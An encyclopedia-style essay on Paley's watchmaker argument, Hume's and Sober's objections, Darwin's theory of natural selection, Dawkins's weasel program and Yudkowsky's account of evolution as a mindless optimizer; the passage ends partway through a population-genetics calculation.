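# Paley's watchmaker argument and evolution as a blind optimizer

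## Paley's watch and Hume's objections

The watchmaker argument is that living things had an intelligent maker. The English clergyman William Paley gave its best-known version in *Natural Theology* (1802), where he compared the organs of animals with a watch lying on open ground. The argument belongs to an older family, the design arguments, which are arguments from some feature of the world to an intelligent maker of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence*, such arguments go back at least to the Greeks and had their greatest influence in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. In 1859 Charles Darwin described a mindless process that could also fit organisms to their surroundings. Philosophers still disagree about how well Paley's evidence, even before 1859, supported his conclusion.

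Paley imagines crossing a heath and striking his foot against a stone. If someone asked how the stone came to be there, he might answer that it had always been there, and it would be hard to show that this was absurd. If he had found a watch instead, the same answer would satisfy no one, and Paley asks why.

David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* appeared in 1779, three years after his death and twenty-three years before Paley's book. Hume was therefore not replying to Paley, although many readers suppose that he refuted Paley's argument. He was attacking earlier design arguments, which he gave to a character named Cleanthes, and he gave most of the objections to a sceptic named Philo. The watch example was already in use, since Philo, restating Cleanthes's case, remarks that pieces of steel thrown together will never arrange themselves into a watch. Whether Hume's objections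 also work against Paley depends on what kind of argument Paley is making.

### From the watch to the eye

The shapes and positions of the watch's parts together produce a regular motion, which tells the hour. If the parts differed in size, shape or order, either nothing would move or the motion would no longer serve that use. Paley describes the mechanism piece by piece, including the coiled spring, the chain that carries its pull to a cone-shaped pulley, the toothed wheels, the balance and the pointer. The wheels are made of brass, which does not rust, and the face is covered with glass so that the hour can be seen. He calls this fitting of parts to an end "contrivance", and he thinks anyone who has understood it will find the inference to a maker "inevitable". Complexity alone would not support that inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pine needles on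 a forest floor, which lie in a very precise arrangement that nobody thinks was planned.

In Chapter 1, Paley then considers facts that might seem to weaken the inference. The finder may never have seen anyone make a watch, and may have no idea how to make one. Paley replies that the same is true of some lost arts, and that not knowing the method only raises our opinion of the artist. He adds that it doesn't matter whether the maker was human, of another species, or of a different nature altogether. Much of the modern criticism focuses on this remark. The watch may keep bad time, but a machine need not be perfect to show that somebody designed it. It may also contain parts with no evident use. If the watch stops when such a part is removed, the part had a use we have not understood. Even if removing it changes nothing, the other parts remain equally good evidence of design.

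Living things come from other living things, and this difference from watches looks more serious. In chapter 2, Paley responds by supposing that the watch produces another watch like itself, perhaps by means of a mould or a set of lathes and files inside it. He thinks this discovery should increase the finder's admiration for the maker. The parent watch makes its offspring only in the sense that a stream of water grinds corn, and nobody credits the stream with having planned the mill. Going back a generation, or a thousand, doesn't help, because the earlier watch needs a designer exactly as much as the later one did. Paley contrasts this with series in which each further term comes closer to a limit, so that an infinite number of terms might reach it. He compares an infinite series of watches to a hanging chain with infinitely many links, which still has to hang from something.

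Graham Oppy, in *Hume and the Argument for Biological Design*, thinks a reader of the time could reasonably have resisted this. People who knew nothing of the age of the earth or the second law of thermodynamics could explain the order in the world at any moment by the order that came before it, without end, and Hume defends such regresses elsewhere in the *Dialogues*. On Hume's side, nothing is left to explain once each watch is explained by the watch that produced it, whereas Paley thinks we must still explain why the series consists of watches rather than stones.

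Chapter 3 applies this reasoning to nature by comparing the eye with a telescope. Both bend light to form an image, and the eye's image falls exactly on the retina. Light entering the eye from water needs a more strongly curved surface than light entering from air, and a fish's lens is accordingly much rounder than a land animal's. Telescope makers had long struggled with lenses that split light into colors and tinged the edges of objects. In Paley's telling, an optician solved the problem by copying the eye, which combines substances of different refracting power. The eye also adjusts itself, which no telescope of the day could do. The pupil widens in dim light and narrows in bright light while staying circular. To view a near object, Paley reports, muscles make the cornea rounder, push the lens forward and lengthen the eyeball. Physiologists now attribute human focusing mainly to a change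 in the shape of the lens, but Paley's argument requires only that the eye adjusts itself somehow. Birds, which peck at things close to their faces and also watch the ground from a height, have a bony rim around the eye and an extra muscle that extend its range.

Paley grants that an eye, unlike a telescope, is part of a creature that perceives, but he sets this difference aside because both form an image by the same means. He also takes the laws of optics as given and declines to discuss their origin. Fine-tuning arguments, which concern the physical constants that life requires, begin with that question of origin.

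### Three readings

Most textbooks present this as an argument from analogy. Put in terms of the eye, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version runs:

1. The eye resembles a telescope in relevant respects: its parts work together toward an end.
2. The telescope has those features because an intelligent human being designed it.
3. Like effects usually have like causes.
4. So, probably, the eye has those features because an intelligence something like ours designed it.

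The deductive reading relies on signs of a mind rather than on the comparison. We supposedly recognize these signs directly, just as we can tell without surveying other speeches that somebody wrote the Gettysburg Address.

1. Some natural things, the eye among them, bear marks of design.
2. No unguided natural process can produce such marks.
3. So an intelligence designed some natural things.

There is a fair case that Paley meant the deductive version. He discusses the watch alone for two chapters before he mentions any organ, which would be odd if the watch were only half of a comparison. He claims "precisely the same proof" for the eye as for the telescope, whereas an analogy would offer something weaker. He also says that the finder need have no experience of watchmaking, which he could hardly say if the argument relied on that experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites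 the view that Paley built the argument this way to avoid Hume's objections. Paley had certainly read Hume's *Dialogues*, which he mentions late in *Natural Theology*.

Philosophers who work with probability prefer a comparison of likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis, in this technical sense, is the probability that the hypothesis gives to what we observe, written Pr(observation | hypothesis). It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Benjamin Jantzen (2014), in *The modern likelihood argument*, treats the result as a special kind of inference to the best explanation, in which an exact principle replaces the vague word "best":

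1. Eyes have certain features that suit them for seeing.
2. Pr(eye | design) is much greater than Pr(eye | chance).
3. An observation supports one hypothesis over another exactly when the first gives it a higher probability than the second does (the likelihood principle).
4. So the eye supports design over chance.

This conclusion does not by itself make a designer probable. *Likelihood Arguments for Design* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, illustrates this with a jar of beans. Suppose the jar holds either an even mix of black and green beans or a mix that is three-quarters green, and you draw a green bean. The draw has probability 0.5 on the even mix and 0.75 on the greener one, so it supports the greener one. But if 90 percent of all jars hold the even mix and only 5 percent the greener, the even mix is still twelve times as probable (0.9 × 0.5 against 0.05 × 0.75).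 To conclude from the eye that a designer is probable, one must also say how probable a designer was before considering the eye, and some defenders simply assume that theism and naturalism start out equally probable.

Oppy gives a more extreme case, in which ten billion planets hold ten billion people each, and every person rolls a fair hundred-sided die once and records a 17. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100^(10^20). Oppy says that if the people have tested the dice and ruled out collusion, they should conclude that it was a gigantic fluke. Many readers would sooner doubt the testers. Still, the case shows that a tiny likelihood does not refute a hypothesis unless some rival is believable enough to replace it.

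### Where Hume's objections land

Hume's first objection to the argument from analogy is that the universe does not closely resemble the things people make. His character Philo says that we infer a builder from a house with complete confidence because we have seen builders produce houses. The universe is so unlike a house that the same inference is only a guess. Philo argues that such inferences weaken as the cases become less alike. Having found that blood circulates in some people, we do not doubt that it circulates in others. The inference from frogs and fishes to people is less secure, and those who reasoned from animals to the circulation of sap in plants turned out to be wrong.

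Philo's objection is somewhat weaker against Paley, because Philo is talking about the universe and Paley about an organ. The lens in an eye is much more like the lens in a telescope than the universe is like a house. Cleanthes already appeals to a body part in this way when he points out that legs and stairs suit each other.

Philo also objects to inferring like causes from like effects. We learn which causes go with which effects by seeing them together repeatedly, and nobody has watched a world come into being. There is only one universe, and we have examined a small part of it for a short time. Cleanthes protests that Copernicus had no second earth to observe in motion either, and Philo answers that astronomers could observe the moon, Venus and the other planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philo's demand for repeated observation is too strict, since Newton extended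 gravity to all matter everywhere from observations just as brief and local. But Newton could draw on many falling and orbiting bodies, while defenders of design cannot point to any organ whose designer has been observed. Richard Swinburne (1968) went further in *The Argument from Design*, arguing that none of Philo's formal objections holds against a carefully worded design argument.

The deductive reading uses neither of those premises. It needs the claim that unguided processes cannot produce marks of design, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. If the claim rests on the fact that every contrivance of known origin came from a mind, the argument is no longer a proof but a modest induction, since nearly all the known cases are human artifacts. Otherwise, we must be able to know without appeal to experience that contrivance requires a mind. Hume has Philo deny this. He argues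 that order is evidence of design only so far as we have found order to come from design, and that for all we can tell in advance, matter may contain the source of its own order.

Cleanthes replies with two thought experiments. In the first, a voice from the clouds addresses every nation at once, each in its own language. Everybody would credit it to an intelligence, however little it resembled a human voice. In the second, books grow and reproduce like plants, so that each copy of the *Iliad* descends from an earlier copy. A reader would still be sure that a mind lay behind the first one. Paley made the same point a generation later with his self-copying watch. The narrator reports that Philo had no ready answer. Both examples, however, involve language, which is evidence of a mind because it has meaning, and nobody has found language in an organ such as the eye.

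In Part V of the *Dialogues*, Hume's Philo grants the analogy and asks what sort of designer it would imply. If the cause must be proportionate to the effect, he argues, we have no right to call the designer infinite, and the faults we find in the world count as the designer's faults. A splendid ship may be the work of a dull carpenter who copied an art that others had improved over centuries of trial and error. Many people join in building a ship, so several gods may have joined in building the world. Or the world may be the first rough attempt of an "infant deity" who then abandoned it in embarrassment. Cleanthes is unmoved because each of these possibilities still includes a designer. He is right that Philo's objections leave this conclusion standing, but his reply doesn't support the further step to a single perfect God. Paley's example of a badly running watch raises the same difficulty,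 since the watch shows that there was a watchmaker but also gives some reason to doubt the watchmaker's skill.

Philo also asks, in Part IV, who designed the designer. A mind able to plan the world would contain an order of ideas, he says, and that order needs a cause as much as the order of matter does. If we may stop at the mind, why not stop at the world? Cleanthes objects that we often name a cause without being able to name the cause of that cause. The finder of the watch does this in inferring a watchmaker, but already knows that there are people. Oppy considers the question of who designed the designer a very powerful objection even to the modest claim that there is at least one designer, because it is no advance to explain complexity in the world by unexplained complexity of the same kind somewhere else. He does not call the objection decisive, and he adds that it need not trouble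 somebody with independent grounds for believing in the designer.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, holds that Hume's objections about resemblance and the single universe fail if the design argument is framed as a comparison of likelihoods. The eye is wet and grows from an embryo, while a telescope is dry and comes from a workshop, but these differences matter only if they change Pr(eye | design) or Pr(eye | chance), and overall similarity appears in neither. A likelihood comparison also doesn't need a sample of other universes. Astronomers can ask which account of the Moon's origin best predicts its composition, even though they have only one such Moon. The regress objection doesn't change Pr(eye | design) either, although it may affect how credible a designer was to begin with. Sober's *A Bayesian Double Negative* addresses philosophers who believe that Hume demolished the design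 argument. Sober agrees that the argument is flawed but thinks Hume was wrong about the details.

### What the designer wanted and could do

The flaw, for Sober, is in the number Pr(eye | design). The bare statement that an intelligence made the eye does not settle how probable an eye with these features is. That depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. If GA₁, GA₂ and so on stand for the possible assumptions about goals and abilities, the likelihood is an average over all of them, with each weighted by how probable it is given that there was a designer:

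Pr(eye | design) = Σᵢ Pr(eye | design and GAᵢ) × Pr(GAᵢ | design)

The following example uses invented numbers and three possible designers to illustrate this. GA₁ wants animals to have eyes much like ours and can make them. GA₂ wants animals to see but has many other ways to arrange it. GA₃ wants animals to have no eyes.

| Assumption | Weight, Pr(GA \| design) | Pr(eye \| design and GA) | Product |
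|---|---|---|---|
| GA₁ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| GA₂ | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| GA₃ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.053 |

The likelihood of design is 0 if all the weight goes on GA₃, and 1 if it all goes on a designer who wanted exactly this eye and could not fail to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sober's point that the likelihood can therefore take any value until there is some independent reason to prefer one set of weights. Inferring the designer's wishes from the eye does not provide such a reason, because the eye is the evidence in question.

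Philo's infant deity, his committee of gods and a perfect creator involve different assumptions about a designer's goals and abilities, so they lead to different predictions about the eye. Theists might weight these assumptions by what they believe about God, but then, as Philosophical Disquisitions observes, they must also say what goal was served by parasites that breed in the eye and destroy it. Many prefer to say that God's purposes are beyond us, which leaves them unable to supply the weights.

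The problem hardly arises with the watch, because we know a good deal about people, including that they like to know the time and can cut gears. We know this from experience, so part of Hume's demand still stands, as a demand for evidence about the designer. This need for evidence also counts against Paley's remark that a maker of another species or another nature would do just as well.

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith describes a warehouse full of German machines that nobody could identify, but that everyone was sure somebody had designed. The example fits Sober's formula well enough, though it looks like a counterexample. The observers didn't know what each machine was for, but they knew that its makers were human engineers who had metal and machine tools and built devices for all sorts of purposes. Whichever of those purposes they guessed, they would expect bolts and machined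 steel. They could average over many possible goals, and they had decent evidence about the makers' abilities. This differs from the case of an eye whose designer might have any abilities and any goals.

Jantzen replies that the chance hypothesis has the same problem. It doesn't fix the probability of an eye either, until someone specifies which particles there were, how they moved and for how long. If naturalists may fill in such details, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him, defenders of design should be allowed to do the same. He concludes that the problem lies in deciding which hypotheses to allow, which the likelihood principle doesn't address. This seems right about design and chance in their bare forms. But it doesn't help Paley much, because he needed design to win the comparison, and on Jantzen's account the comparison has no result. It also leaves open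 that a more detailed natural hypothesis might have assumptions we can check, by measuring a rate or digging up a fossil, which nobody has managed to do for assumptions about what a designer wants.

Lydia McGrew answered Sober in 2004 that a likelihood argument doesn't require specific knowledge of the designer's motives and abilities. We may have reason to think the evidence more probable on design than on chance while knowing very little about the agent. To see how this could work in the formula, suppose, again inventing the figure, that the eye has a probability of 1 in 10^50 on chance. A weight of only one in a million on GA₁ then contributes 0.0000005 to the eye's probability on design, which is more than 10^43 times its probability on chance. Sober's side can still ask what evidence supports that weight, or any other. But the less probable the eye is on chance, the stranger it is to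 insist that the weight might be too low to favor design.

McGrew's point is therefore strongest against pure chance and much weaker against a rival that makes eyes reasonably probable. If some natural process gave the eye a probability of 0.01, the eye would still favor design, which gives it a probability of 0.053 under the weights in the table. But if most of the weight on GA₁ moved to GA₃, making the three weights 0.01, 0.3 and 0.69, design would give the eye a probability of 0.008, and the eye would favor the natural process.

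## How natural selection produces the appearance of design

Before Darwin, anyone who doubted that a mind had made the eye could point to two natural processes, neither of which made an eye probable. One was a single lucky assembly, in which matter falls into the shape of an eye by accident. The other was the Epicurean hypothesis, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, that matter passes through countless arrangements and only those able to persist remain. Darwin's process, cumulative selection, is repeated selection among heritable variants, with each round starting from what the last one kept. Critics often attack evolution with calculations that apply only to a lucky assembly.

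### Hume's Epicurean hypothesis

In Part VIII of the *Dialogues*, Hume has Philo revive the Epicurean hypothesis, which Philo calls the most absurd system yet proposed. Epicurus took matter to be infinite, but Philo supposes a finite number of particles, which can take only finitely many arrangements. He concludes that in endless time every arrangement must occur infinitely often. This doesn't strictly follow, because the particles could cycle forever through a few arrangements and never reach the rest.

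Philo then offers a version that doesn't need every arrangement to recur, in which some force keeps matter moving. Nearly every arrangement is disorderly, and the next motion destroys it, but one that can keep its form while its particles come and go will last. Any such arrangement would look designed, because it could last only if its parts fitted one another and their surroundings. Philo therefore thinks it useless to cite how well animals' parts are adjusted as evidence of design, and asks how an animal could survive otherwise.

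Cleanthes answers that animals have much more than they need for survival. People could manage with one eye and one ear, and the human race would have continued without horses, dogs, most kinds of fruit, camels in the Arabian desert or magnets for compasses. Philo rightly admits that his Epicurean hypothesis is incomplete, though he says that every rival has gaps too. On his hypothesis, a form either persists or breaks up, and nothing favors a good eye over a barely adequate one.

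Paley discusses both ideas in chapter 5 of *Natural Theology*. Some people suggested that something had to fill the eye socket, and that it might as well have been an eye. Paley replies that chance may produce a wart or a pimple but has never produced a watch or a telescope. Against the Epicurean hypothesis he has three objections:

1. We see no process at work that keeps bringing new kinds of creature into existence.
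2. Many forms that could survive are missing. There might have been nations of people with no fingernails, one nostril or no sense of smell. If every possible form once existed, these did too, and nobody can say why they vanished.
3. Living things fall into regular classes, with species grouped into genera. The remains of an unplanned jumble should show no such order.

Paley compares the Epicurean hypothesis to a story in which molten metal once ran into every possible shape, and our watches and steam engines are the shapes that survived. His objections to the hypothesis are good, but they don't apply to Darwin's theory, which differs from it on each of these points.

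### What Darwin added

The first addition is heritable variation. Offspring differ slightly from their parents and from one another, and they pass on some of these differences. New kinds of creature therefore don't have to appear all at once, and the process that Paley could not see at work occurs in every litter. Breeders already used this variation. In *Difficulties on Theory*, the sixth chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin reasons from how farmers improve their sheep by selection to what happens to varieties in the wild.

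Darwin adds that some variants leave more offspring than others, and this answers Cleanthes. An animal with one eye might well survive, but it would have to compete with animals that had two. Because an animal's success depends on how it does against its rivals and not on meeting a minimum standard, selection can go on producing improvements long after survival is secure. Selection explains only traits that benefit the animal itself or its relatives. The magnet is not an adaptation, and camels tolerate deserts because this was useful to camels, though people later took advantage of it.

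Small gains also accumulate. Some living squirrels have slightly flattened tails, others have wider bodies with loose skin along their flanks, and flying squirrels have a broad sheet of skin between their limbs that works as a parachute. Darwin argues that each structure helps the squirrel escape predators, gather food faster or survive a fall where it lives. A lineage could pass from one form to the next if individuals with slightly fuller membranes did better in each generation. On the Epicurean hypothesis, matter would have to form the whole flying squirrel at once by chance.

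Natural selection reaches only forms that a chain of workable steps connects to existing ones, so not every possible form arises. It also eliminates many forms that could have survived without competition. Darwin expects each improved form to exterminate its parent and its less successful competitors. Paley's hypothetical people with one nostril may never have arisen, or they may have been displaced by people with two.

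Common descent explains why species fall into regular classes. According to Darwin, similar species share an ancestor, and each replaced that ancestor and the forms in between as it adapted to its own region. Intermediate forms are especially vulnerable because they tend to live in a narrow zone between two larger populations. Their smaller numbers make them easier to wipe out and give selection fewer favorable variations to preserve. Darwin compares them to sheep on a strip of hills between mountains and plains. The hill farmers have smaller flocks, so they improve their breed more slowly, and their neighbors' sheep eventually replace it. If lineages branch repeatedly while the intermediates die out, the survivors will form groups within groups.

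Paley also asks what use a duck's webbed feet would be without water, or a woodpecker's bill without rotting trees full of insects. In the *Origin*, Darwin mentions geese with webbed feet that live on dry land and woodpeckers that live where no tree grows. Inheritance from ancestors with different habits explains these mismatches more easily than a maker who fitted each animal to its present way of life.

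Paley's self-copying watch has inheritance but no variation or selection. Every copy is the same, and none leaves more descendants by keeping better time, so tracing the series back never leads to a simpler watch. In Darwin's theory, each step back can leave less to explain, because the ancestors of an eye become simpler until only a patch of light-sensitive cells remains. Selection still cannot explain the first thing that copied itself with variations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a parallel debate over whether the origin of life requires a designer.

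### The weasel program

Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) explains how cumulative selection produces complexity. The watchmaker in the biologist's title is natural selection, which is blind because it has no foresight. To show how cumulative selection differs from chance, Dawkins imagines a monkey at a typewriter with 27 keys, 26 for the capital letters and one for the space. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces.

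There are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40, so a monkey that starts afresh after every failure needs about that many attempts on average. Dawkins estimated that his computer would take about 10^30 years to make them. Under the Epicurean hypothesis, the phrase would have to arise in roughly this way.

Dawkins's program works differently:

1. It starts with a random string of 28 characters.
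2. It copies the string repeatedly, with a small chance of error in each copy.
3. It picks the copy most like the target phrase, however slight the resemblance.
4. It copies that one in the same way, and continues until it reaches the target.

Dawkins reports three runs, which took 43, 64 and 41 generations (quoted in Godfrey, 2011, *Monkeys, Typewriters and Evolution*). The number depends on the settings. A similar demonstration from the High Altitude Observatory, an American center for solar research, uses only ten sentences per generation and typically takes a few thousand generations, which is still negligible compared with 10^40.

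The mathematics behind the difference is fairly simple. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, consider someone guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. After each round the guesser learns which letters are right, keeps them, and guesses again at the others. The chance that a given letter is still wrong after r rounds is (1 − 1/K)^r, so

Pr(all letters right within r rounds) = [1 − (1 − 1/K)^r]^L

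From this they derive the average number of rounds, which is very nearly

(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 0.5

For the weasel phrase, with L = 28 and K = 27, this comes to about 104 rounds. The number grows with the logarithm of the length because all the letters improve at the same time. In each round, the guesser corrects about one in 27 of the letters still wrong. Doubling the phrase to 56 characters would add about 18 rounds, although it would square the number of possible strings. Wilf and Ewens also give an example with 20,000 genes, each with a one-in-40 chance of improving in any round. Improving all of them takes about 390 rounds, although the number of possible combinations has more than 32,000 digits.

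Dawkins's program, as he describes it, doesn't lock correct letters in place. A copy can lose a correct letter, but another copy has usually kept it. Choosing among many copies also lets the program finish in fewer than 104 generations.

A more serious limitation is that Wilf and Ewens treat each correct letter as an advantage by itself. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) study how long a population takes to find a new function. In their basic model, every genetic sequence outside a target region is equally fit, so selection cannot guide the population toward the target. Unless the target region is extremely broad, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Running many independent searches at once does not solve the problem. The time becomes manageable if some process, such as gene duplication,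 keeps producing new starting points a few mutations from the target. Cumulative selection is therefore fast when the intermediate steps are useful, but when they are not, finding a new function depends on starting close to a sequence that works.

Critics more often object that the program has a fixed target. The programmer chose the phrase in advance, so the program seems to rely on the intelligence it was supposed to do without. Dawkins himself called the model misleading in this respect in the same book, because evolution has no distant goal and selection depends only on short-term survival and reproduction. *War of the Weasels* explains that the target was included to teach cumulative selection, and that the genetic algorithms used in industry and research contain no such description of the answer. In *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins discussed other people's programs for evolving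 spider webs, which score each web by the flies it would catch. These programs are given no description of a good web, yet they produce webs similar to real ones. The weasel program is a poor model of evolution, but it does show that a process that keeps partial successes can succeed even when the chance of success in a single attempt is tiny.

### The eye in small steps

Darwin knew that the eye would be the hardest case for many readers. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, he admits that its formation by natural selection seems "absurd in the highest degree". Opponents often quote only this admission, but Darwin goes on to say that it once seemed equally absurd that the earth moves around the sun. He thinks that if many gradations exist between a simple eye and a complex one, each useful to its owner, and if eyes vary and offspring inherit the variations, the difficulty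 lies in our imagination.

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, tried to estimate how long this would take. They begin with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. They then change its shape in small steps, keeping only changes that let it detect more spatial detail. The patch sinks into a pit, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The pit's opening narrows and forms a rough image, as in a pinhole camera. Protein in the opening becomes denser until it forms a lens.

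The sequence takes 1,829 steps of 1 percent each, which together multiply to a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. To convert this into time, Nilsson and Pelger assume that half the variation in a trait is heritable (0.5), that selection is weak (0.01) and that individuals differ little (0.01). Multiplying these gives a change of 0.00005, or 0.005 percent, in each generation. At that rate, the sequence takes about 364,000 generations, which is less than 400,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year.

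This is a calculation about anatomy, and *The Evolution of Complex Organs* corrects the common description of it as a simulation. The model assumes that light-sensitive cells already exist and that selection favors sharper vision throughout. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports that the estimate broadly holds when the assumptions are varied, but notes that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye, without the nerve circuits that vision requires. The figure therefore doesn't show how long real eyes took to evolve, but it is still strong evidence against the claim that there was too little time. Even if the process were a hundred times slower, it would take about 36 million generations, and animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years.

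### Parts that need one another

The biochemist Michael Behe argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some biological systems are irreducibly complex, meaning that they have several interacting parts and stop working if any one of them is missing. A mousetrap, for example, catches no mice without its spring. Behe reasons that an earlier version of such a system that lacked a part would have done nothing useful, so selection could not have preserved it.

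The usual reply is that a part may have had a different use before it joined the system. Two of the three small bones that carry sound through the human middle ear evolved from bones that formed the jaw joint in our distant ancestors. Darwin relied on changes of this kind too. He noted that the steamer duck uses its wings as flappers, the penguin uses them as fins, and the ostrich uses them as sails. He warned that these are not the steps by which birds evolved flight, but he thought they showed how many kinds of transition are possible. A part can also begin as an improvement and become indispensable once other parts depend on it. So even if a system fails today without one of its parts, earlier versions of it may have worked without that part.

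Behe is right that selection cannot build toward a function that helps only once every part is in place, and Chatterjee and colleagues show how slow the search can be without useful intermediates. But to use this against Darwin, a critic must show that a particular system had no intermediates that were useful for any function. The lack of a known route is weak evidence for that, especially for soft or microscopic structures, which leave few fossils.

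### Did Darwin refute design?

As a student, Darwin admired Paley. In his *Autobiography*, he wrote that Paley's argument had once seemed conclusive to him but failed now that natural selection had been discovered. People could no longer argue, he wrote, that the hinge of a bivalve shell must have had an intelligent maker, as the hinge of a door does. The argument's failure leaves open whether there is a designer.

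The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what it would take for a new explanation to explain a designer away entirely:

1. The new explanation accounts adequately for the facts.
2. The evidence supports it.
3. It is better than the old explanation in one of those two respects.
4. It makes no essential reference to the designer.
5. Nothing that underlies it makes such a reference either.

Suppose a rich man dies and his relatives suspect his niece of poisoning him. Investigators find that he mixed up his medicines, and this explanation meets the first four conditions. The relatives then suggest that the niece switched the bottles. She is no longer part of the immediate explanation of his death, but she may still have caused it.

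For organs such as the eye, natural selection plausibly meets the first four conditions. Defenders of design who accept this can still argue that it fails the last because a designer chose the laws under which selection operates. The idea is older than Darwin. Francis Bacon wrote more than two centuries earlier that God works through the laws of nature without violating them, and Paley allowed that a designer might produce things indirectly.

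Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and one of Darwin's main American supporters, accepted natural selection but proposed that God had led variation along beneficial lines. Darwin answered in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868) with the example of a man who builds a house from stones that have fallen from a cliff. The builder picks wedge-shaped stones for the arches and flat ones for the roof. Natural causes gave each stone its shape, and nobody would say that the stones broke as they did for the builder's sake. Darwin also asked whether God had made pigeons vary so that breeders could produce fantails for their amusement. If not, he saw no reason to think that the variations behind wild species were guided. But he admitted that an all-knowing creator would have foreseen every result of the laws of nature, and he found this problem as insoluble as that of free will and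 predestination.

Gray's proposal that variation is guided adds little to the explanation of adaptations. Wilf and Ewens use a rough estimate that one new mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, and guidance that produced so many useless or harmful variations would look much like no guidance. A designer of the laws is harder to dismiss, because it need not interfere with any variation. But one can nearly always keep an agent in an explanation by placing it earlier in the chain of causes, just as someone who has seen a video of people making crop circles can still claim that aliens were controlling the people's brains.

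To make a stronger case, defenders of design need evidence that someone designed the laws of nature. The eye is not such evidence, because given those laws, natural selection makes the eye equally probable whether or not anyone chose them.

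## Evolution as an optimizer without a mind

If natural selection made the eye, Paley was right that luck could not explain it but wrong that it needed a designer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for warning about the dangers of artificial intelligence, makes a similar argument in *An Alien God* (2007). He compares the theologians with believers in spontaneous generation, who thought mice could form by themselves out of straw and dirty shirts. He sides with the theologians, because life does need an optimization process, meaning one that reliably reaches outcomes that rank high by some measure and are rare among the possibilities. Natural selection is such a process, and it has no mind. The theologians were wrong to assume that an optimization process must plan ahead and care about what it makes.

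### Foxes, wasps, elephants and the retina

A fox's jaws suit it for tearing rabbits, while a rabbit's legs suit it for escaping foxes. These traits work against each other, but nobody designing a toaster oven would include one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Yudkowsky remarks that many rival gods would explain this conflict better than a single god, and Hume's Philo had already proposed several gods. Selection explains it without any gods, because it operates separately in each breeding population. Genes for catching rabbits spread among foxes while genes for escaping foxes spread among rabbits, and nothing coordinates the two.

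Conflict doesn't explain all the suffering in nature. Ichneumon wasps paralyze caterpillars, and their larvae then eat the caterpillars alive. Darwin could not persuade himself that a kind and all-powerful God had intended this. Yudkowsky adds that the wasp could also numb its prey with almost no disadvantage to itself. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death wouldn't reduce reproduction, at least if the animal can no longer help its relatives. But a gene for a painless death would leave no more copies than a gene for a slow one, so selection doesn't favor it.

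The vertebrate retina illustrates evolution's lack of foresight. Its light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerve fibers that carry their signals, and the fibers leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina to the brain. In octopuses and squid, the light-sensitive cells lie in front. An engineer could turn the vertebrate retina around and reroute the nerves at the same time. A mutation that turned the cells without rerouting the nerves would blind the animal, so selection would eliminate it, however good the finished arrangement might have been.

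Later optical research has made the retina a weaker example of bad design. Long support cells called Müller cells guide light through the nerve layers to the receptors, somewhat as optical fibers do, and may sort colors in a way that helps daytime vision. The receptors also benefit from lying against the tissue that nourishes them. The blind spot remains, and some of these benefits may be later improvements to a layout that selection could not undo. Still, Yudkowsky's explanation of why selection cannot redesign the retina is stronger than his claim that the layout looks stupid to an engineer.

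A designer could have given rattlesnakes their rattles to benefit hikers, but natural selection favors only traits that help the snakes or their relatives. Yudkowsky regards this restriction as the main strength of the theory of natural selection, since a theory that could explain any outcome would predict nothing. Sober argued that the bare design hypothesis has this weakness.

### Measuring optimization in bits

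In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a way to put a number on such achievements. One ranks all the possible outcomes, finds what share of them are at least as good as the outcome reached, and takes the logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits. Dawkins's weasel phrase, the single best of 27^28 strings, scores about 133 bits.

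The score measures how rare the result is among the possibilities, not how efficiently the process found it, so a monkey that eventually typed the phrase by luck would also score 133 bits. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that his formula ignores the number of attempts, which is usually what people care about when comparing search methods.

Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One commenter replied with a case in which any optimizer would be expected to score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the probability of that score without one is only 1 in 1,024. As with Paley's eye, weighing the evidence requires comparing how probable the result is under each hypothesis.

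The ranking can also be a problem, because it can be chosen to fit any outcome. After thirty coin flips, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed goal must improve our predictions by more than it complicates the theory. Selection passes this test fairly well, because biologists can rank traits by how many gene copies they leave and apply the same ranking to species they haven't yet studied.

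### How slowly selection works

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky uses standard formulas from population genetics to show how inefficient selection is. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers 3 percent more offspring than others have, so that s = 0.03, in a population of N = 100,000. Then:

- Chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s = 0.06
- Generations needed, if it does spread ≈ 2 ln(N)/s = 2 × 11.51/0.03 ≈ 768

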